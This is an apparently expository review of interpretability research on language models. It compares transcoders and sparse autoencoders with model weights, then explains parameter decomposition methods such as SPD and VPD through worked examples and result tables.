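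Unmatched latents can also be the most useful ones to a reader. For instance, some transcoder latents respond to a particular two-word phrase, which neurons almost never do. How many such latents a transcoder has depends on how it was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder's best latent for a phrase was most active on that phrase for only 2.6% of phrases. This rose to 21.7% with a training method that also makes smaller subsets of latents reconstruct the output. Both transcoders distinguished texts with the phrase from texts without it about equally well.

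The latents for "red" in Gemma 3 4B show how a latent can correspond to the weights without copying a neuron. The output direction of one of them is approximately

0.68 n_1 + 0.38 n_2 + 0.15 n_3 + 0.09 n_4

where each n is the output direction of a neuron. The first neuron is active on "red" and "transparent", and the second on colour words in general, so the combination is more specific than either. It has a similarity of 0.85 with the latent, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. A search for single-neuron matches would miss this latent's connection to the weights. The example comes from one prompt, so it doesn't tell us how many of the unmatched latents are like this.

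### A model whose units are known

Comparing latents with neurons is informative only if neurons are reasonable units. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) avoids this uncertainty by training a language model whose units are known. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule allows only eight of them to be active at each token. An MLP's output is therefore always a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of structure that SAEs and transcoders are supposed to find. The neurons are also easy to interpret. Given only a short description of a neuron, a language model correctly judged whether the neuron was active on a text 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

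The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving both 8,192 latents with eight active. For each real neuron, they found the latent with the most similar output direction, and then they averaged these similarities:

| | Average similarity to the real output directions | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.465 | 0.038 |
| Transcoder | 0.709 | 0.010 |

This is good evidence that predicting a layer's output from its input reveals more about the weights than reconstructing the output does. The SAE's task was easier in one respect, because it received the output it had to reconstruct. A perfect solution was available, but the SAE learned other directions. The transcoder's advantage also didn't depend on sharing the layer's TopK rule. When Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active latents or the rule for selecting them, the transcoder's similarity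 to the real directions was always at least 1.5 times the SAE's.

However, the transcoder's directions were on average well away from the real ones. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions would score about 0.24 on this measure, because each neuron is compared with its best match among 8,192 directions in a stream of only 256 dimensions. This gap remained even though the transcoder had the right width, the right number of active latents and the same kind of nonlinearity as the layer, and left only 1% of the output unexplained.

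Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar when they trained gated MLPs to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. An imitation of the same width explained 97.7% of the variance, but only 73% of the original neurons had a close match in it. One an eighth as wide explained 85% of the variance, and fewer than 1% of the original neurons had a close match. A network can thus come close to a layer's output with largely different weights.

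Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192. Each dense neuron mixed many sparse ones. About 150 sparse neurons made up 80% of what a typical dense neuron responded to, and 80% of a sparse neuron's activity went to about 20 dense neurons. The dense neurons' weights reflected this mixture too. Averaging the sparse neurons' weights, in proportion to their share in a dense neuron, gave a similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's actual weights, compared with 0.15 for shuffled averages.

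A transcoder that copied the dense imitation's neurons would match the layer's Jacobian very well but miss the 8,192 simpler units that the layer had learned to imitate. If the MLPs in ordinary language models are like this imitation, the lack of agreement between the 13 transcoders' unmatched latents and the weights would suggest that current transcoders fail to find such units, rather than that neurons are the best units available. It is unclear how similar ordinary models are to the imitation, which learned from a layer that was sparse by design. A useful next step would be to train transcoders on the imitation and see whether they recover the sparse layer's neurons.

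### Readable latents from random weights

If readability were a good sign that latents reflect learned computation, latents from an untrained model should be hard to read. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested this with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream of several versions of each model:

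- the normal, trained model
- a version with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a version that kept the trained tables of token vectors and randomised everything else
- the model as it was before any training
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared

For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then judged whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activated the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the two versions. In the smallest models, however, the randomised versions scored lower, so the problem seems to get worse as models get larger.

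Most of the structure probably comes from the text. Suppose a token's vector is a sparse combination of some directions, so that x = D z and most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

W x = (W D) z

which is a combination of new directions with the same sparse z. An SAE can therefore still find latents for particular words, even though the weights have learned nothing. In small experiments, passing data through a random MLP even seemed to make it sparser, but the researchers don't know which effect matters more in full transformers. The control destroys this structure because the same word no longer has a consistent vector.

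Another measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. This was entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. It is 0 if a latent is active on only one token, and ln 8, or about 2.1, if it is equally active on eight. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represented more abstract properties. In random models it stayed lower, because the latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The study therefore doesn't show that SAEs capture nothing from a model's training. One could even say that an SAE describes a random network correctly, since such a network only passes on information about the tokens. But a high readability score alone isn't evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

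Transcoders may also be easier to interpret. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders with an added linear path from input to output were more interpretable than SAEs that increased the model's loss by the same amount. The results from randomised models are a reason not to treat this as evidence about the weights.

Finding latents whose activity correlates with a behaviour has a similar limitation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines how Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a statistical test ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, when removing a latent had an effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the probability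 of the answer would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on how activations and answers varied together were correct in only 17% to 35%.

The difference arises mainly because natural prompts vary the activations in only some directions, while removing a latent may move them in another. Two models could agree on all of those prompts and still respond differently when the latent is removed. Gradients avoid this problem because they are computed through the model's actual weights, but they are local, describing only the effect of small changes in the activations. Guo and colleagues present them as a guide to specific interventions, not as proof that the latents are the right units.

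### Connections between latents

Even if the latents within a layer were right, the connections between them could be wrong. The toy model in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, discussed earlier, skipped an intermediate step while reproducing every output perfectly. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it increases only a little when a latent already active in an early layer also writes the results of later layers. For example, a latent that writes with length 1 to each of four layers has a joined decoder of length 2, while four separate latents would have a total length of 4.

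Some evidence suggests that this also happens in real language models. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer latents' contribution to the answer came from the first two layers, while the contribution from single-layer transcoders built up evenly across the model. At least one of these accounts must be misleading about where the model computes its answer, but the comparison can't show which because nobody knows the true circuit.

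Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two public cross-layer transcoders. The more closely a latent's encoder matched a neuron, the less the latent wrote to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They consider this preliminary evidence that the transcoders' connections across layers don't reflect the original model's computation.

A different problem arises with SAEs that use TopK. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied what happens to the latents at one layer when someone removes a latent at the layer before. An attribution graph predicts this from gradients and assumes that the same latents stay active. But with TopK, a tiny change can replace one active latent with another. Suppose only the two highest scores count, and a small intervention has this effect:

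| | First latent | Second latent | Third latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before | 5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Activations before | 5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Scores after | 5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Activations after | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Activations the graph predicts | 5 | 2.9 | 0 |

The scores have moved by only 0.1, but two activations have changed by 3. Such swaps are common. In SAEs for Pythia-70M that keep 16 of 32,768 latents, removing one latent changed the set of active latents at the next layer in 84% of cases. The graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li reduced it to 0.121 by applying the predicted changes to all the scores and then selecting the top 16 again. The ordinary graph's error was only 0.075 with a ReLU SAE, where a latent that turns on starts from zero instead of jumping.

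Although the corrected graph predicted the latents more accurately than the ordinary graph, it predicted the model's behaviour less accurately. Li wrote the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured how well they predicted the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form, as in "The parents are". The average error was 0.146 with the ordinary graph and 0.285 with the corrected one, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change at all.

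The swaps themselves are the reason. In the example above, replacing the second latent with the third changes the SAE's reconstruction a lot, although the model's real activation has hardly moved. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct must therefore change in the opposite direction to compensate. Li's test kept that part fixed, so the swap had more effect than it should have. So which latents are active near the cutoff depends partly on the SAE's selection rule, and someone who correctly predicts a swap may learn little about what the model does next.

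SAEs trained with different seeds can contain much of the same information about connections while dividing it into different latents. Li trained SAEs with several seeds and tried to rewrite the graph from one in terms of the latents of another. Only 20% of the decoder directions corresponded to a single direction in the other SAE, but sparse combinations of directions recovered 85% of the graph, measured by its squared size. When Li kept only the latents that were active in the second SAE, the share recovered fell to 47%. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered about three quarters of the loss. Some agreement between the graphs is expected, because both use the same Jacobian, which comes from the model's weights.

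## How can the weights themselves be split into mechanisms?

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weight matrices, rather than its activations, into pieces that add up to the original matrices. Countless different splits add up exactly, so the method needs a rule for picking out the pieces the model uses as separate mechanisms.

### Singular value decomposition

The simplest rule is a standard technique from linear algebra, singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes a matrix M as

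M = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + ...

SVD splits a weight matrix into pieces, each of which reads along a unit vector v_i and writes along a unit vector u_i. The read directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the write directions. The singular value σ_i measures how strongly piece i acts. SVD requires no data or training, and it gives a single answer unless some singular values are equal.

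*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites a 2022 report that SVD splits transformer weights into highly interpretable pieces. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* reports the same for MLP matrices. It argues that SVD has the advantage of working directly on the original weights, while SAEs and cross-layer transcoders are approximations that take a lot of computing to train.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used SVD to look for several functions inside a single attention head or MLP. For each task, such as predicting "he" or "she", they gave every piece a mask m_i between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to minimise

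KL divergence from the original predictions + λ Σ m_i

A small share of the pieces was enough to reproduce the model's behaviour closely. Some pieces consistently pushed the prediction towards "he" or "she", and rescaling them reliably changed the answer. Others remained hard to interpret.

SVD can't produce more pieces than the matrix's rank, which is a problem if the model uses superposition. The earlier toy network stored three features in two dimensions as a triangle. Its matrix has the rows (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87), and one valid SVD takes each row as a piece. The first piece responds to all three features, and representing the second feature takes both pieces. Splitting the matrix by columns instead gives three pieces, each reading one feature and writing that feature's direction. When only one feature is present, only one piece produces an output. SVD can't find this split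 because the matrix has rank two and the three write directions aren't at right angles.

SVD also doesn't account for anything that happens after the matrix, so it gives the same pieces with or without a ReLU. When the toy network recovers the first feature, the transposed matrix gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0). If we split this matrix into one piece per output, we can fully or partly remove the second and third pieces without changing the final output, because ReLU sets their contributions to zero anyway. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their method as similar to SVD, except that it allows more pieces than the matrix's rank and chooses them by their effects on the rest of the model.

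### What a good split should achieve

That method belongs to a line of work that began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). The paper treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, or a single vector in "parameter space". A mechanism is another vector of the same length, with zeros for the weights it doesn't involve.

If a mechanism is a direction in parameter space, it can span several neurons, heads or layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons in different layers. They argue that a single direction in parameter space still implements this fact. Removing that direction from the weights should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

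The set of mechanisms should have four properties:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Researchers can remove the unneeded ones in any combination without changing the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The first property alone isn't very useful, because a neuron-by-neuron description also has it. Braun and colleagues want few, simple pieces because they aim for the shortest description of what the network uses on each input.

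This approach assumes less about the form of the computation than transcoders do. A transcoder can compute things the original layer couldn't, because it has extra width and a different nonlinearity. Any combination of pieces of the weights is a possible set of weights for the original model, with the same width and nonlinearities.

### Why any combination?

It might seem enough to check that the needed pieces reproduce the output when all the others are off. A two-by-two matrix shows why it isn't. Let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), so that it doubles the first input and triples the second. The natural split has two pieces:

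- A, which reads along (1, 0) and writes along (2, 0)
- B, which reads along (0, 1) and writes along (0, 3)

The input (1, 0) needs only A, and B contributes nothing whether it is on or off. The input (1, 1) needs both, and the output is (2, 3).

Now add a spurious piece C, which reads along (0.5, 0.5) and writes along (2, 3). For the input (1, 1) its dot product is 1, so C alone gives the correct output. It also looks more economical, since it does with one piece what otherwise takes two. The pieces no longer add up to W, but a filler piece equal to −C fixes this, and we can declare the filler unneeded on every input. If we also declare A and B unneeded at (1, 1), the results are:

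| Pieces switched on | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| C | (2, 3) |
| C and A | (4, 3) |
| C, A and B | (4, 6) |
| C and the filler | (0, 0) |
| All four | (2, 3) |

This split would pass a test that switches off all the unneeded pieces together, and also one that leaves every piece on. It fails the any-combination test because switching A and B back on gives (4, 6), twice the correct output. C is the weight counterpart of the "red square" latent discussed earlier.

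Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case, a lookup table. For every text in the training data, one could invent a piece that gives the model's exact output on that text and label it as needed only for that text. One more piece would make the total equal the original weights. This split reproduces every output with a single piece per text, but anyone could build it from the outputs alone. It wouldn't explain how the model works or apply to a new text.

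The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose the model needs pieces 1 and 2 for one text and pieces 2 and 5 for another. If the unneeded pieces make no difference, a model with only pieces 1, 2 and 5 will give approximately the right output on both. Researchers could start with single texts, merge their explanations into an account of one behaviour, such as closing brackets, and work up towards the whole model. With the lookup table, merging any two explanations would make both fail.

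### Selecting pieces with gradients

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains a set of randomly initialised vectors in parameter space. For each input, it runs the original model and uses gradients to estimate how much each vector affects the output. It then adds up only the k vectors with the highest estimates and runs the model again with that sum as its weights. Training penalises any difference between the two outputs, any difference between the sum of all the vectors and the original weights, and the rank of the matrices in the selected vectors.

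Rank is a whole number, so gradients can't reduce it directly. APD instead penalises the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power p below 1. With p = 0.5, the penalty is 1 for a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 1.41 for a matrix with two singular values of 0.5, so it pushes training towards fewer, larger singular values.

APD recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three kinds of toy model. One stored features in superposition, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread each function over several layers.

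*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why APD was impractical for larger models. Each of its vectors takes as much memory as the whole model. APD also finds the right mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings, and one of those settings is k, the number of mechanisms per input, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. It relies on gradients, which can be a poor measure of how much a part matters. APD also doesn't enforce the any-combination requirement, because it tests only one combination per input, with the selected vectors on and the rest off. Braun and colleagues knew that it could match the model's outputs through a different computation, and in some experiments they also trained it to match some hidden activations.

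### Testing random combinations

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaces the full-length vectors with rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, which each belong to one weight matrix. This saves memory, because a rank-one piece of a 768 by 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to store, 768 for each direction, while the full matrix takes 589,824. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, so the method can separate features in superposition.

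SPD defines a subcomponent's importance on a given input by how far it can be ablated without changing the model's output. Measuring this directly would take too many runs of the model, so SPD trains a small network, the causal importance function, to predict it. The network's output g is 1 if the subcomponent must stay fully on and 0 if it can be ablated entirely.

To test the prediction, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask between its predicted importance g and 1, runs the model with the masked weights, and penalises any change in the output. The mask is always 1 for a subcomponent with an importance of 1, but can be anything from 0 to 1 for a subcomponent with an importance of 0, so the method samples many combinations over the course of training. A separate penalty on g keeps the importance function from assigning high importance to every subcomponent.

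In the two-by-two example, the importance function would have to detect the input (1, 1) and select C for it. That would move part of the computation out of the weights and into the importance function, which isn't part of the model. Random masks penalise this. If C stays on while A, B and the filler get independent random masks, the squared error at (1, 1) averages about 2.2, while the split that doesn't rely on this selection has no error.

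SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones on which APD struggled. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to attention. SPD's original importance function for a subcomponent depends only on how strongly that subcomponent reads from the current position. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the function might have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more for what follows "manager". The paper added a small attention layer so that the function can take other positions into account.

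One test of SPD used a two-layer model trained to copy. Each sequence contains a special token twice, the second time at the very end, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. SPD found the expected two steps, with a single subcomponent in each query and key matrix. Only the second layer's value matrix needed more. It had 11 subcomponents and used about five at a time, presumably because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens. SPD needed fewer pieces than SVD to match the model's output.

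### Testing the worst combinations

Random masks can miss rare combinations that cause large errors. In the two-by-two example, the squared error averaged 2.2 but was 13 for the output (4, 6). With thousands of subcomponents, random sampling is very unlikely to find the worst case. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained on a language model with only random masks, they could find permitted masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

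Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for harmful masks during training. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_c^T + Δ

where the sum runs over the subcomponents and Δ is whatever they leave out. Including this remainder makes the total exact by definition. Its causal importance is always 0, so the model has to work whether it is on or off.

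The mask for a subcomponent with importance g is

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 0.3 and r is 0.5, for example, m is 0.65. The masked matrix W' is the sum of m_c u_c v_c^T over all subcomponents, plus the remainder multiplied by its own mask. The importances differ from token to token, so the model runs with different weights at each position in the text.

VPD chooses r both at random, as in SPD, and by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts r to increase the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original ones. This search can only vary the masks within the range that the importance function allows. If removing a subcomponent damages the predictions, training can raise that subcomponent's importance or change the subcomponent itself.

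Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it measures | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under masks chosen to do damage | Makes unneeded pieces removable even in bad combinations | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence under random masks | Keeps typical combinations accurate and stops training from stalling early | 0.5 |
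| Importance minimality | Σ g^p per token | Keeps the number of needed pieces low | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | A further charge on pieces that many tokens need | Separates unrelated jobs that share a piece | 0.0001 |
| Remainder size | Mean squared entry of Δ | Makes the subcomponents alone add up to the weights | 10,000,000 |

The weights aren't comparable, because the losses are on very different scales. The remainder's entries, for instance, are tiny even before squaring.

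The exponent p in the importance loss falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At first, the penalty on an importance of 0.1 is only 0.01, which makes training easier. By the end it is 0.4, which strongly pushes small values toward zero. Splitting a needed piece into two halves doesn't reduce the penalty, since the model still needs both halves and each has an importance of 1. By contrast, training can sometimes lower a penalty on activation size by spreading the same activation over several latents.

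The causal importance function in VPD is a transformer that reads the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices at every position, including later ones. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. A function this large could do a lot of computation itself, so the result depends heavily on the masks preventing this. Researchers can use the function to see which subcomponents matter on a text, but the subcomponents come from the model's weights.

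Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to split a whole small language model into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which each token needs around 200.

### Splitting gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, proposed a method called L3D that avoids ablation. It takes an input x and the model's output y_r for another, randomly chosen input. It then calculates the gradient

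G = ∇_W D(f(x, W), y_r)

where f is the model and D measures the distance between two outputs. G has one entry per weight, which says how fast this distance changes as that weight changes. If the model doesn't use some part of its weights on x, changing them slightly has no effect, and the gradient there is zero.

L3D then looks for a set of low-rank directions in parameter space, called subnetworks, such that a few of them can rebuild G for any pair of inputs. One trained matrix converts G into a score for each subnetwork, the method keeps only the largest scores, and a second trained matrix converts these back into an approximate gradient. This resembles an SAE applied to gradients instead of activations.

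In a toy model with five features in two dimensions, L3D found one subnetwork per feature. It left 19% of the gradient unexplained, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between the features. In a multi-layer model that squares each of its five inputs, L3D again found one subnetwork per input, but the error was 32%. They think much of this error came from allowing too few subnetworks to be active. Moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the outputs that subnetwork was responsible for, even over fairly large distances.

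Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention layer of a small language model trained on children's stories into 100 subnetworks. One subnetwork mattered most where "Thank" precedes "you", and another after "Once upon". They found most of the 100 interpretable, but the error was 40%, and they describe these results as preliminary.

L3D's subnetworks don't have to add up to the weights. In the two-by-two example, the input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 0). If the reference is (0, 3), the output for (0, 1), and D is squared distance, then the gradient has the rows (4, 0) and (−6, 0). The −6 belongs to the weight from the first input to the second output. This weight is zero in W, but its gradient is nonzero because increasing it would move the output towards the reference. L3D therefore finds directions in which changing the weights would affect the output, and these may include connections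 that the model doesn't have.

L3D also relies on gradients being accurate for larger changes. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that this works well in current models because these models have more weights than they need, and that it could fail for models trained differently.

### How much robustness should a split have?

Taken literally, the any-combination requirement can be too strict. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents affect a token's score through interference, half raising it by 0.1 each and half lowering it by 0.1 each. The score is right with all of them on or all of them off, and with random masks it is typically off by about 0.3. But keeping only the 50 that raise it changes the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues note that testing against such deliberately chosen combinations would rule out splits most people would accept, because in models with superposition the idle circuits always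 add a little noise.

They try to separate real defects from noise by limiting how closely the search can adapt to one text. When they evaluate a split, the search has to use the same values of r for every text in a batch. Interference has different signs on different texts, so values that exploit it on one text will mostly fail on the rest. A spurious piece does damage on many texts, so shared values can expose it.

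Training uses a version of the search that needs less compute. It keeps one set of r values for each place in the batch, carries them over as new texts arrive and improves them three times per training step. This search could get stuck on values that the decomposition has already been trained to withstand, so the evaluation starts from scratch.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest basing it on the ablations researchers would realistically make. For example, researchers might remove the subcomponents needed only in texts about biology to make the model forget biology. That combination would be very unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated text, and even if it did, the model would do worse only on that text. Their current split withstands a short search for damaging ablations but not a long one, and they suspect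 it could be made much more robust.

This standard is reasonable for planned edits. But someone who wants to merge thousands of explanations into one account of the model will use combinations that nobody tested, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether the current split is robust enough for that.

### Rank as a measure of simplicity

The pieces must be required to be simple, because otherwise the whole model would count as one piece. SPD limits each piece to rank one, but a rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated mechanisms. Suppose one mechanism reads along (1, 0), another reads along (0, 1), both write along (1, 1), and no input uses both. Their sum reads and writes along (1, 1), so it is still rank-one, and it gives the right output on every input. Separating them doesn't lower the importance loss, since each input needs one piece either way.

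Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical construction in which this happens on a larger scale. It has 64 circuits in layers of width 21, arranged in groups of eight that share an origin or target. The circuits in each group sum to a rank-one matrix, so minimising only rank and importance would not favour separating them. They also saw signs of the problem in practice, where some subcomponents seemed to do one job when the input pointed along their read direction and an unrelated job when it pointed the opposite way.

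The frequency loss is meant to discourage merging separate pieces into one subcomponent. For a subcomponent with importance 1 on n tokens in a batch and 0 on the others, the penalty is n log₂(1 + n), before averaging. A merged piece that is important on 6 tokens has a penalty of 6 log₂ 7, or 16.8. Two separate pieces, each important on 3 tokens, have a total penalty of 2 × 3 log₂ 4, or 12. The ordinary importance loss is 6 in both cases, so the frequency loss favours separating them.

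This formula came mostly from trial and error, but the paper also gives an argument for it. Writing down a subcomponent with limited precision causes a small error every time the model uses it. Keeping the total error below some limit therefore takes more precision for subcomponents the model uses more often, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often the model uses them.

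Rank can also make a simple computation look complicated. The two-by-two identity matrix leaves its input unchanged, yet it has rank two and takes two subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. The losses keep down the number and complexity of the weights used on each input, which they regard as only a stand-in for what researchers want, a short description of what the model computes with those weights, including what happens at the nonlinearities.

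### Putting pieces together

Because each subcomponent is rank-one and belongs to a single matrix, researchers have to group subcomponents to recover larger mechanisms. In toy models they can do this by eye. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues use a clustering procedure that looks for the grouping with the shortest description. Its cost is

Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

where s_i is the number of tokens on which group i is important, k is the number of groups, r_i is the rank of group i and α sets how much rank matters. The first term is the number of bits needed to say which group is important, and the second covers describing its contents.

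Suppose there are about 1,000 groups, so that log₂ k is roughly 10, and two rank-one subcomponents are each important on 100 tokens. Kept separate, they have a total description length of 2,000 + 200α. Merging them lowers this to 1,000 + 200α if they are always important on the same tokens, and raises it to 2,000 + 400α if they are never important together. If they are important together on 50 tokens, merging shortens the description only when α is below 5. The choice of α therefore partly determines what counts as one mechanism, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune it carefully. They rarely used the clusters, since the individual subcomponents were already fairly interpretable.

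The procedure also compares importances only at the same position in a text. In the copying model described above, the query subcomponent acts at the last token and the matching key subcomponent acts at an earlier one, so the procedure could miss that they work together.

Clustering after training has another drawback. Suppose two subcomponents form one mechanism, and their effects cancel on some text. Removing only one would change the model's output on that text, but removing both would not. VPD tests the subcomponents separately, so it will count both as important there. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters, and suggest clustering during training as a possible solution.

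### What depends on the data

SVD needs only a matrix, but APD, SPD, VPD and L3D also need inputs, because which pieces the model uses depends on what it is processing. These four methods can separate two mechanisms only if the data contain inputs that use one without the other. In the discussion of Bushnaq and colleagues' post announcing VPD, one participant expected the method to have trouble with circuits that the model uses at every position of every text, or always uses together.

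With too little data, training can also create a new circuit instead of finding the one the model has. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. These sentences leave most of the model unused, and training can write a smaller circuit into the unused part. To counter this, they replaced only some of the layers at a time, so that the pieces in one layer had to work with the original weights in the others. They found 96 active subcomponents, including some specific to each athlete.

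Even a large dataset may contain no text on which the model uses a particular mechanism. That mechanism's weights will still be in the total, either in the remainder or in subcomponents that never count as important, but none of the reconstruction tests would show what the mechanism does or which weights belong to it.

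## What does splitting the weights reveal in a small language model?

VPD split the four-layer language model into about 10,000 rank-one pieces, each of which tends to matter on a recognisable kind of text. In the attention layers, some pieces carry out one computation across several heads, which someone studying the heads one by one would miss. Six pieces are enough to make the model predict "her" after "The princess lost", but about 150 are needed for that prediction to hold with the others on or off in any combination.

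### How well the pieces reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents to divide among the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. Training left most of them idle. Only 9,972 ended up with an average causal importance above one in a million, and a typical token needs 205 of these, or about 2%. The numbers vary a lot between layers, which the paper counts from 0:

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed per token |
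|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 45 |
| 1 | 848 | 19 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 50 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92 |

To see how much of the model these pieces capture, the researchers ran it with different pieces switched on, always without the remainder, and measured the loss on text held back from training:

| What is on | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
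| Each by a random amount between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column gives the share of training compute the original model had used when it had the same loss. Loss falls slowly late in training, so an increase of 0.01 is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. With only the needed pieces on, the model has about the same loss as the original did 12% of the way through training.

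An earlier SAE with 16 million latents scored 10% on this measure when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's result compares well, since it covers every layer, but the two models differ enormously in size and the measure depends on how efficiently each was trained. Bushnaq and colleagues could have raised the score for the needed pieces by training for it directly, but they chose not to because a decomposition can score well on that test by using spurious pieces like the one in the two-by-two example.

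The search for damaging combinations is a harder test. On a batch of 128 texts, it had these effects:

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8, so the longer searches find settings far worse than guessing uniformly. After 20 steps, the text the model writes still makes some sense.

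### Comparison with transcoders

VPD's lead over transcoders depends on how the transcoders are trained. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts, whether counted per matrix or per MLP output, and for the same total number of active weights.

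But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on predictions too, VPD's lead disappeared. The best transcoders then did better than VPD, but only when tested in the way they were trained. Some had trained on clean inputs from the original model, and others on inputs that contained the errors of the transcoders below them. The table shows how much each method raised the loss:

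| | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Transcoders trained together on inputs with errors apparently learn to correct each other's mistakes. A transcoder trained this way can help produce good predictions without resembling the layer it replaces. VPD's results are stable partly because its training includes many partial combinations of pieces, and partly because every combination runs through the model's own nonlinearities.

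Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less brittle. Replacing a single layer with its transcoder raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and replacing all four layers raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. So the comparison is mainly evidence that VPD's pieces still work when the rest of the model changes. It doesn't show that VPD needs fewer pieces for the same accuracy.

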